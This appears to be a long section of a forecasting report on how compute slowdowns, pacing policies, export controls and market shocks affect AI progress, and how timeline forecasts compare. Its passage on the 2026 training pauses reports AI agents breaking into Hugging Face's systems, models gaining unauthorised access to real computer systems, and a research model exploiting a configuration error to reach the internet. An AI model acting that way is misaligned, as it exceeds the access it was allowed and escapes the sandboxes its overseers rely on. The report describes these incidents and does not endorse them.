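How much the pace falls when compute grows more slowly depends on how much of past progress compute caused. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive an answer for METR's time horizon. They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, so that

growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency).

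Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. For algorithms they use the same research equation as GATE, but with experimental compute as the only input. Algorithmic efficiency then eventually grows λ/φ times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the company's research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and the equation becomes

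growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/φ) × growth of research compute.

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so the equation can only hold for those years if ε was constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. With the paper's values of about 0.45 for ε and 0.95 for λ/φ, the horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. That fits OpenAI's record, in which the two grew at nearly the same rate.

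Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is constant by comparing models that differ in size but not in algorithms. They used two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data. Correcting for this raised the explained variation to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because it covered only two families and some flattening remained.

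The forecast is based on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press. The projection follows the historical trend until about 2028 and then slows. Under this projection, an AI with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the historical trend continues. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than it would on the historical trend.

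The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. If growth halves two years from now, a milestone two years away isn't delayed at all, but one six years away arrives in ten years because its last four years of progress take eight.

The result depends far more on whether ε declines with scale than on how the model treats staff. If staff also contribute to algorithms and keep growing in number, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If ε declines with scale, as the flattening may indicate, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

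The derivation assumes there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve algorithms ever faster without more chips. Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on that assumption. If METR is right that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, labour from AI systems is already an input that the equation leaves out. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as a cause, so faster growth in experimental compute could still have contributed. AI systems doing research also run on chips, so a cut in compute would reduce their number. According to Zvi, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would best test the paper.

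The horizon trend has also steepened since 2024, so the paper's assumption of one constant growth rate no longer fits well. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months from there, it reaches one working month in about May 2027. OpenAI's projected slowdown comes later, so it would not delay that milestone. The seven-year figure is best read as an illustration of how sensitive distant milestones are to compute, not as a current forecast.

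### Slower compute growth without any policy

In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would probably slow even if governments do nothing and investors stay calm, because larger projects take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a new data centre takes one to two years. A project costing around $300 billion would need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. The lead time from planning a project to deploying its product grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute.

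Lead times matter because investors don't know what the returns will be. They fund a tenfold expansion, see what it earns and then decide on the next, rather than funding a thousandfold expansion at once. Longer lead times slow each round. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that lead times would delay this to around 2035.

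Epoch AI gave several reasons the effect might be smaller. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, investors could learn about returns before deployment from better benchmarks, and a government could pay for everything up front. Epoch AI also expected companies to keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of their chips for training.

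Investors showed little sign of reluctance in 2026. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, the largest initial public offering in history. This is evidence against the idea that uncertain returns were already limiting investment, but it is little evidence about construction times. A stock of compute that grows 2.2-fold a year takes almost three years to grow tenfold, so lead times lengthen by only about four months a year. New chip factories become necessary at about 20 times OpenAI's 2025 stock. If Epoch AI is right, most of the slowdown would come after 2026.

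Earlier warnings of a slowdown in compute growth were premature. After the large models of 2020, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that costs, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating many processors would soon end the rapid growth of training compute, and that the slowdown might already have begun. Training compute for the largest models had grown 600,000-fold since 2012, or about 5.3-fold a year, and it was still growing about fivefold a year in 2025.

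Forecasters should not add Epoch AI's delay to a company's own spending plan, which probably already accounts for it. OpenAI, for example, presumably knew how long data centres take to build when it projected its spending. The AI Futures Model's compute series also already included a slowdown, with the growth of experimental compute falling from about threefold a year to twofold by 2030.

### Progress with a tenth of the compute

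Slower growth would still leave a company with at least as much compute as it has today, but a strict policy or the destruction of data centres could remove most of it. In July 2026, an analysis based on the AI Futures Model estimated how much progress would slow if a leading company's research compute fell to a tenth, with training, experiments and automated researchers all cut by the same proportion. In the median estimate, progress was about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

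Older models handle such a cut badly because they calculate effective compute as

effective compute = all training computation so far × today's algorithmic efficiency.

A forecaster could simulate the cut by dividing the first term by ten. The company's best AI would then become much weaker overnight in the simulation, even though the company would still have it. The forecaster could instead leave past computation unchanged and make the total grow more slowly. Every new algorithm would then improve all the computation the company had ever done, as if it had repeated its old training runs without using more compute, and the cut would slow progress by about half at most.

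The newer approach applies an algorithm only to computation done after its discovery:

effective compute added per year = training computation that year × algorithmic efficiency that year.

After a tenfold cut, the company keeps its AI but adds effective compute at a tenth of the old rate. The pace then recovers somewhat as better algorithms make the smaller training runs more productive. It never recovers fully, because research is slower and because reaching the same capability with fewer chips requires better algorithms, which are harder to find.

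If research effort falls by a factor of k, and φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, the eventual slowdown is

N = (k × 10^φ)^(1 / (1 + φ)).

When φ is zero, ideas never get harder to find, and progress slows only by the factor k. When φ is very large, better algorithms cannot make up for the cut, and progress slows by the full factor of ten. With k = 2.5 and φ = 1, progress slows by a factor of √25, or five.

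The estimated slowdown barely depends on when the cut happens. With median parameters it ranges from 5.2 to about 6, and a cut two years before the AC gives about 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from the present speed of algorithmic progress. Another important input, the effect of experimental compute on research, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The method treats all of a company's training as one continuous run. Companies sometimes have to start a model from scratch, which would take much longer with a tenth of the chips, so the true slowdown may be larger.

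Compute stays constant after the cut on both sides of the comparison, so "six times slower" is relative to a company whose compute has stopped growing. If the step from one milestone to another takes a year at constant compute, it takes about six years with a tenth as much. The delay would be longer relative to a company that kept buying chips as usual.

The effect of freezing compute at its current level depends strongly on when the freeze starts. In a run of the AI Futures Model with parameters that put the AC in 2030, freezing training and experimental compute at the start of 2027 delayed it to 2039. Freezing them at the start of 2029 delayed it only to March 2031. On the first day of a freeze, the company has as many chips as it would have had anyway, and the shortfall grows over the following years. By 2029, most of the growth needed for the AC had already happened.

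In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a training simulation to its published model, which let it estimate how long particular limits on compute would delay each milestone.

### What pacing policies would buy

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published that month, proposes several policies for the American government. The simplest is a pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. A less drastic policy would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose results are published, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. In its simulations, the group assumes that the safety research improves capabilities as much as using another 5% of compute for that purpose would. Another option is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine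 months after it finishes training.

In the group's modelling, these policies add time at different stages. A fixed limit on compute adds most of its time while AI is relatively weak. The nine-month rule allows faster progress early on and slows it more later, when AI does more of the research and an outdated model is a greater handicap. Two policies that delay superintelligence by the same amount can therefore leave very different amounts of time for studying nearly superhuman systems. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues against pauses for this reason and favours limits on research compute that change with AI's capabilities.

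In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. It roughly estimates that a cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one, and Anthropic committed to trying 14 days. Lifland published estimates for both waiting periods, using the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as milestones.

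| Policy | Modelled median delay |
|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Intelligence explosion: about a year |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | SAR: about 2 months; TED-AI: 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | SAR: about 2 weeks; TED-AI: about 4 weeks |
| Six-week pretraining pause, research continues | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |

A waiting period delays the SAR by roughly its own length and the TED-AI by nearly twice as much. Companies have to wait again for each improved model, and they depend more on those models after the SAR. The estimates for 60 to 90 days generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a company could make many small improvements without waiting. The estimate for 14 days assumes that companies follow the rule throughout the period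 of rapid improvement, not just as an experiment.

The cap, by contrast, is a one-off cut in the level of compute. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research before any cap. Reducing that to 15% is a 4.3-fold cut. If the company's total compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year, as OpenAI's did, its research compute would return to the original amount after about 22 months. It would still be lower than it would have been without the cap, but it would be growing as fast as before. A fixed percentage therefore delays progress without permanently lowering its growth rate.

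*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a LessWrong post, finds that caps slow progress immediately, while rules on which models companies may use for research have more effect in the long term. It slightly favors caps and describes combining the two as ideal.

All these estimates assume that companies comply. The main concern in Lifland (2026), *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, is unmonitored compute. A company could follow a waiting period on the chips that auditors inspect and break it on others. Evasion could make the AC delay much shorter than the table implies, so a forecaster should multiply the modelled delay by a guess at the rate of compliance.

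Foreign competitors also limit the delay if the milestone is the first AC anywhere. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind American ones but would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because they learn from American models and algorithms. It concludes that an American slowdown alone can gain at most about a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without American work to follow. It adds that each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so giving up a large share of compute shrinks the lead less than one might expect. For the same reason, a cap is less effective at delaying AI.

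### An investment crash in each model

Unlike a cap, a crash takes effect only after a lag, because companies still receive the chips they have already ordered and paid for. Compute might grow almost normally for a year or so, so an AC that was ten months away would probably arrive before the crash affected it.

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend can model a crash as a longer doubling time, and the equation from Whitfill and colleagues helps guess how much longer. Suppose that research budgets stay flat for two years, so compute grows only because hardware gets cheaper. On GATE's figures, cheaper hardware accounts for 0.4 of the 1.7 doublings a year in training compute, or roughly a quarter. If time horizons also grow at a quarter of their usual pace, they make six months of progress in those two years. A milestone that was originally 21 months away would then need another 15 months at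 the usual pace, so it would arrive after 39 months, a delay of a year and a half.

Hiring would probably slow as well, since the same investors pay for staff and chips. If researchers and compute slow down in proportion, the result is the same as if only compute mattered. The simple equation therefore suits a crash better than an export control, which leaves a company's staff in place.

In the AI Futures Model, the forecaster lowers the compute and staff series by hand, and the hard part is deciding how the leading company would use its remaining chips. If lenders demand repayment while customers keep paying, the company may move chips from research to serving customers. Based on the estimate that a tenfold cut in research compute slows progress sixfold, halving it in this way would slow progress by a factor of about 1.7. But if the crash comes because customers stop paying, the chips that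 served them become idle, and the company could use those chips for research at little extra cost. It might also buy chips cheaply from competitors that fail. An industry-wide crash could then delay the first AC much less than the fall in total investment suggests.

GATE, where the planner sets investment, cannot show these effects because it has no individual companies.

Recovery takes longer than the crash if investors cancel projects with long lead times. Suppose that funding disappears in 2028 and returns in 2030. A company can hire researchers and rent idle chips within months, but a chip factory cancelled in 2028 and restarted from scratch in 2030 would not be ready until 2034 or 2035. A forecast is therefore more accurate if it models a short period of flat compute followed by several years of slower growth than investors would like, rather than two flat years and an immediate return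 to the old growth rate.

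## What real interventions and market shocks have done to the trends

The delays in the previous section all come from models. Since 2022, governments, AI companies and investors have also caused real shocks, and forecasters can try to measure each one's effect. The basic method is to extend the trend from before the shock, compare it with what followed, and check what else changed at about the same time.

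### Interrupted time series

Statisticians call the formal version of this comparison an interrupted time series. The analyst fits one equation to data from before and after the shock:

score = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)

T is the date of the shock, and D is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The old trend is a + b × t, c measures a sudden jump or drop, and d measures a change in the growth rate. A temporary stop should give a negative c, because progress resumes at its old pace from a lower level than the trend predicted. A lasting slowdown should give a negative d. The method suits cases like a smoking ban, where researchers may have years of monthly hospital admissions from before and after the law, and a neighbouring region without a ban for comparison.

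AI offers far fewer data points. Suppose a company releases six models at even intervals over a year, and each one's ECI score has a random error of about 2 points. The growth rate fitted to those six scores would have a standard error of about 2.4 points a year. If true growth were 15 points a year, the estimate could easily fall between 10 and 20, so a shock that cut growth by a quarter would probably go unnoticed. Outsiders also see only released models, so a shock to training shows up months late. And there is no good comparison group, because the leading companies buy the same chips and learn from one another's work.

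### Export controls and the Chinese lag

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of AI chips above certain limits on processing speed and on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, which had slower links, until the department restricted that too a year later. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, but that summer it agreed to let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. The rules tightened again in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in data centres outside China, and Nvidia paused some deliveries to South-East Asia, according to *Sledujeme první větší trhliny v AI boomu?*, a commentary in the Czech business newspaper Hospodářské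 noviny.

An interrupted time series analysis requires data on how far behind Chinese models were before the first export controls in October 2022. But ChatGPT came out the following month, and Chinese companies released most of their competing models in 2023. Nearly all the useful data therefore comes from after the controls began. The policy has also changed direction several times, so there is no single date at which to look for a break.

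Forecasters can measure the lag itself. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it described as comparable to OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Epoch AI has put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months. The 2026 estimates given earlier are similar, at four to eight months. All these estimates come from different methods, so comparing them can't reveal a slight change in the gap, but they don't suggest that Chinese companies have fallen steadily further behind.

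If Chinese companies would at best have drawn level without the controls, the controls have so far delayed them by no more than their current lag of about eight months.

Something seems to have been offsetting the shortage of chips. If Chinese companies could train with only a tenth as much computation as American ones, they would reach any given size of training run about 17 months after the US, since the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year (log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years). A seven-month lag corresponds to a difference of only about 2.6-fold. Either the real difference in training computation is much smaller than tenfold, or Chinese companies make up for it by using chips more efficiently and learning from American models. DeepSeek did use its chips very efficiently, training V3, the model underlying R1, on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China before the rules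 changed in 2023.

Supporters of the controls can point to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. They also argue that the date of a country's best model is the wrong measure, because a country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of an equally good AI. Sceptics reply that American companies had a head start and much larger budgets, and would probably be ahead anyway. Chinese companies could also smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and the November 2026 rules against renting suggest that it was happening. The lag therefore reflects controls that leaked, and stricter ones might do more. Forecasters still can't tell from this evidence how large the lag would have been without any controls, which both sides need to know to support their case.

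### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to a misconfigured test environment. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

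| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments, on unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending October 1 |

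OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives another reason for the first two pauses. The company had early evidence that Astra, its next model, might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading AI company has committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns. But OpenAI continued smaller training runs, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company also continued other research and work on customer products.

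Anthropic's pause was smaller than headlines suggested. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, compared with two weeks at OpenAI. But according to OODA Loop, Anthropic paused only the higher-risk environments, external cybersecurity tests and, briefly, its in-house tests of unreleased models. By the end of August it had resumed most reinforcement learning. It may have lost more time by reassigning staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers joined the security, reliability and privacy teams, and that researchers who normally worked on pretraining were told to work on safeguards.

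OpenAI's September pause was the broadest, because it also took away models that staff used in their research. It began after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the resumption on October 23, three weeks after training restarted. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company on the pause's length.

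The two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days. If OpenAI had made no progress on those days, its ECI score would be about one point lower than otherwise, assuming it gains 15 points a year. Its time horizon would be about 13% shorter, assuming a doubling time of four months. Measurements of the newest models are much too noisy for effects this small to show up in public scores. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed can't be used to detect them either, because it compares much longer periods.

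Later releases show only that the pauses didn't stop the companies for long. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model would be available soon, and its release began that week. By late November, OpenAI had also released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and people were using Anthropic's Fable 5.2, according to thezvi. Some of these models were probably well advanced before the pauses, so any delay may mainly affect their successors. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had delayed frontier research, but it didn't say by how long.

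The safeguards may delay progress more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute (computation used to run models) for the work it covers. The AI Futures Model suggests that progress slows sixfold when compute is cut tenfold. If so, a 20% overhead on all research compute would slow progress by about 15%, or a month and a half in every year. The actual slowdown should be smaller because the monitoring covers only some kinds of work.

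Better internal data could make future pauses measurable. According to thezvi, OpenAI published a record in November of how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved, and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is less noisy than a benchmark with a few hundred questions, and a company can calculate it during a training run. But it would not have captured most of what happened in 2026, because the pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

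### Electricity and memory chips

Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026. A pause like this can delay new data centres but doesn't disconnect those already running. Since a large site takes one to two years to build, the loss of computation would mostly come in 2027 or later. Companies can also build elsewhere or generate their own electricity, so the megawatts delayed in Texas would overstate the loss.

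Grid connections were already slow in many places. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) summarises a report by the credit-rating company Moody's, which found that connecting can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. Developers of several American projects are trying to secure their own power plants. Moody's expects data-centre capacity to keep growing in 2027, but US construction to be slower and more expensive than planned. Investors expect more obstacles after the November midterm elections, which the Democrats won. Hospodářské noviny argues that the results threaten the pace of later expansion more than the capacity already under construction.

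Memory chips are also scarce. Moody's found that customers had reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will produce in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia has committed about $390 billion to secure memory and other parts, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026).

The shortage has made capital spending a worse guide to computing power. Meta attributed one increase in its 2026 spending forecast to more expensive components, so at least part of that increase buys no additional computing power. Chen (2026) calculates in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* that 26.8 cents of every dollar the five largest cloud operators spent in the June 2026 quarter went to Nvidia, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. Over those three quarters, their total spending rose roughly 72%, while their purchases from Nvidia rose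 about 39%. Memory prices explain some of the difference, but Amazon and Google also design their own AI chips, which add computing power without adding to Nvidia's sales.

A forecaster who assumed steadily falling chip prices when converting budgets into chips would therefore have overestimated compute growth in 2026. The memory shortage also means that an investment crash wouldn't reduce total computation until demand fell below what the factories can make, because waiting buyers would take any cancelled orders.

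### Share prices and spending plans

On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. Investors worried that if DeepSeek could train a strong model so cheaply, AI companies would need far fewer chips. But within two weeks, Alphabet announced capital spending of about $75 billion for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 spending.

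The quarterly figures, from Chen and from PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), show no dip afterwards:

| Quarter | Capital spending by five large American technology companies |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | about $97 billion |
| September 2025 | $105.8 billion |
| June 2026 | $181.5 billion |
| September 2026 | $230.4 billion |

Spending might have grown faster without the fall in share prices, but there is no sign of that. R1 also gave companies reasons to spend more, because cheaper AI can attract more users and a strong Chinese competitor can make falling behind seem more dangerous. The figures therefore reflect the combined effect of the model and the market's reaction to it.

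The falls of late 2026 had more to do with money. Nvidia's market value peaked at about $5.8 trillion in early October, then declined as investors grew wary of high share prices and heavy borrowing. Alphabet's shares fell 12.3% in one day after it reported that its cloud revenue had doubled, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links this partly to the spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which totaled up to $828 billion for the year. In the third quarter, all but Microsoft spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in.

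An unrelated scandal then made the fall much worse. *Nvidia shares sell off as CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive resigned on November 12. He had had an affair with a woman whom the US government had investigated for spying for China. Nvidia's shares lost as much as 14%, or $601 billion, in intraday trading, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 10% After Jensen Huang Resigns*. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* reports that the shares lost another 23% in the week to November 20, their worst week since 2008, and that the S&P 500 index of American shares ended that week at least 10% below its recent high.

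Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23 after pressure from Trump. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Shares Skyrocket 31% After Trump Takes Credit* reports that the shares rose 31% that day but remained more than 30% below their peak. They fell on each of the next two days. Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*, a Reuters report, attributes the renewed slide in AI shares to the cost of data centres and doubts about their returns. The scandal clearly added to the fall, but it can't be the only cause, because the decline started weeks earlier and resumed after Huang returned.

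So far, spending plans have hardly changed. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) lists 2026 spending forecasts of about $220 billion at Amazon and $195–205 billion at Alphabet. Alphabet had just raised its range, and Meta raised the bottom of its own. Microsoft cut its forecast from about $190 billion to around $170 billion, by one estimate. Alphabet expects a significant increase in 2027, and Amazon expects to spend clearly more than this year.

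But the companies published these plans with their October results, before the worst of the fall, so the plans aren't evidence of how companies responded to it. Nvidia's November 17 results are slightly better evidence. Five days after Huang left, the company forecast sales of $130 billion for the following quarter, up from $115.8 billion, but those sales largely reflect earlier orders. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

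If spending falls, smaller companies will probably cut first. Neoclouds, which rent out AI computing capacity, depend heavily on debt, and the yield on bonds from one of the largest, CoreWeave, rose to almost 18%. If a neocloud borrowed at 18% to buy chips that lose 30% of their value in a year, the depreciation rate GATE uses, the chips would have to earn 48% of their purchase price in the first year, after running costs, to break even. At 6% interest, they would have to earn 36%.

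Nvidia had made it easier for some neoclouds to borrow by promising to pay their data-centre rent if they defaulted. Its maximum exposure to all such infrastructure guarantees had reached $118 billion by the end of October. Colette Kress, who ran the company while Huang was away, said Nvidia would become more selective about whom it helped, Observer reports. A fall in confidence could therefore tighten credit and reduce the supply of computation, even if the largest companies keep to their plans. Those companies are also committed to much of their future spending. In mid-2026 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had about $1 trillion in data-centre leases that had not yet begun, according to Moody's.

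### Sizes of effect

| Case | Effect that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Export controls since 2022 | Zero to about eight months' delay for Chinese companies; no measured delay for American ones |
| OpenAI's pauses | At most 25 days for most of the work affected, and less than two months for the largest run |
| Anthropic's pause | Less than the several weeks for which it stopped part of its training |
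| Memory shortage | Less computation per dollar; no measured delay in capability |
| Share-price fall of January 2025 | No visible cut in spending |

The delay estimates for the pauses are upper limits. They are based on how long work stopped, because no capability series shows a break. If research that continued during a pause made up most of the lost time, as the AI Futures Project's simulations suggest, the real delays could be only days.

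Several shocks are too recent to measure. The Texas pause and the November export rules affect chips and buildings that companies would have started using in 2027 or later. The first spending plans to reflect November's fall in share prices should appear with the companies' results in early 2027, and any effect on AI capabilities would come later.

*Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), a German investors' report from December 4, relays a Wall Street Journal story that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November, almost 20% below its internal target for the quarter. OpenAI has reportedly reserved about $750 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and others. DeepSeek's release made investors doubt whether AI companies would need so many chips. A lasting revenue shortfall at OpenAI would raise a more serious doubt about whether one of the largest buyers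 can pay for them.

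## Comparing forecasts with one another and with later events

The median dates in the table below range from 2027 to 2098. Policy and market shocks can't explain this spread, because they have not yet visibly changed any capability trend. Converting the forecasts to the same terms removes some of the spread, and enough has happened since 2021 to check several of the forecasts.

### Current forecasts side by side

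| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Statistic | Date made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | No substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | AC | As fast as technically feasible | Median November 2027 | August 2026 |
| Halstead | AC | As fast as technically feasible | Median January 2029 | August 2026 |
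| Lifland | AC | As fast as technically feasible | Median January 2030 | August 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system announced | None | Median October 2032 | July 2026 |
| AI Impacts | Machines better at all tasks | No major negative disruption to science | Median 2042 | December 2024 |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI on sale | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP experts | AGI on sale | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 | April–May 2026 |
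| AI Impacts | Machines better at all occupations | None | Median 2098 | December 2024 |

The choice of milestone produces the widest gap, between 2042 and 2098 in AI Impacts' survey. A reader who saw only one of these dates would think AI researchers were far more sceptical than LEAP's superforecasters if the date was 2098, or less sceptical if it was 2042.

The choice of statistic can also exaggerate a disagreement. Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, according to Astral Codex Ten. Comparing his 50% date of 2034 with the AI Futures Project's 2027 suggests a seven-year gap. But the project gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028, and Alexander gives a similar milestone 25% by about the same date, so their probabilities differ by a less dramatic 10 to 40 percentage points.

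AI Impacts' date for all tasks, 2042, is about ten years later than Metaculus' date for general AI. Part of that gap could come from the AI Impacts survey's use of two question formats. If the results from the two formats still differ in the same proportion as in 2023, the 2042 date combines about 2037 from the group asked in one format with about 2050 from the group asked in the other. The researchers also answered in December 2024, 19 months before the Metaculus figure.

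Other gaps remain after conversion. Lifland's August median is 20 years earlier than that of LEAP's experts, but an AC only has to write code, while LEAP's AGI has to do nearly all desk work. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of the AC, so his date for something like LEAP's AGI would be around 2032. Unlike LEAP's forecast, his excludes deliberate slowdowns, and adding the 30% chance of a five-year delay used in earlier examples would move that date to the mid-2030s. However, LEAP's 2050 median excludes futures without AGI this century. Including them moves the median to about 2057, so the gap is still more than 20 years. LEAP's experts and Lifland therefore disagree about AI itself, or about obstacles much larger than a five-year delay.

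### An earlier comparison

In January 2023, when the field looked quite different, researchers at Epoch AI reviewed the main timeline forecasts and rated them by how convincing they found them. Among models of how AI develops, they preferred Cotra's biological anchors, which had a median of 2052. Among methods that ignore the details of AI, they preferred Davidson's base rates, which had a median after 2100. Among forecasts based on judgement, they preferred the one from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, which had a median of 2043.

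Most forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than the first two of these dates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Cotra's premises held up unusually well. Progress since 2020 came largely from more computation, and better algorithms multiplied its effect. But her median forecast now looks about 20 years too late.

The growth rates can explain most of the error. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, that hardware would improve twofold about every two and a half years, and that algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Together, these rates give between 1.2 and 1.4 doublings of effective compute a year. *GATE* puts the central estimate of what a brain-like AI requires 36 doublings above the largest run at the start of 2025, so Cotra's rates would reach it in the early 2050s.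 With the same requirement, the 2.7 doublings a year that *GATE* takes from recent data would reach it in about 2038, more than a decade earlier.

### Revisions since *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has published enough forecasts to show how the same people responded to new evidence. The milestone changed between forecasts, so the rows of this table are not strictly comparable.

| Date made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
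|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC: late 2029 | AC: mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | AC: mid-2028 | AC: earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | AC: November 2027 | AC: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR: likely in 2027 | SAR: 2027 |

When *AI 2027* appeared, its date for the intelligence explosion was already earlier than its lead writer's median. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because he still thought it the most probable single year, and because changing the story would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning that about four in five futures would be slower.

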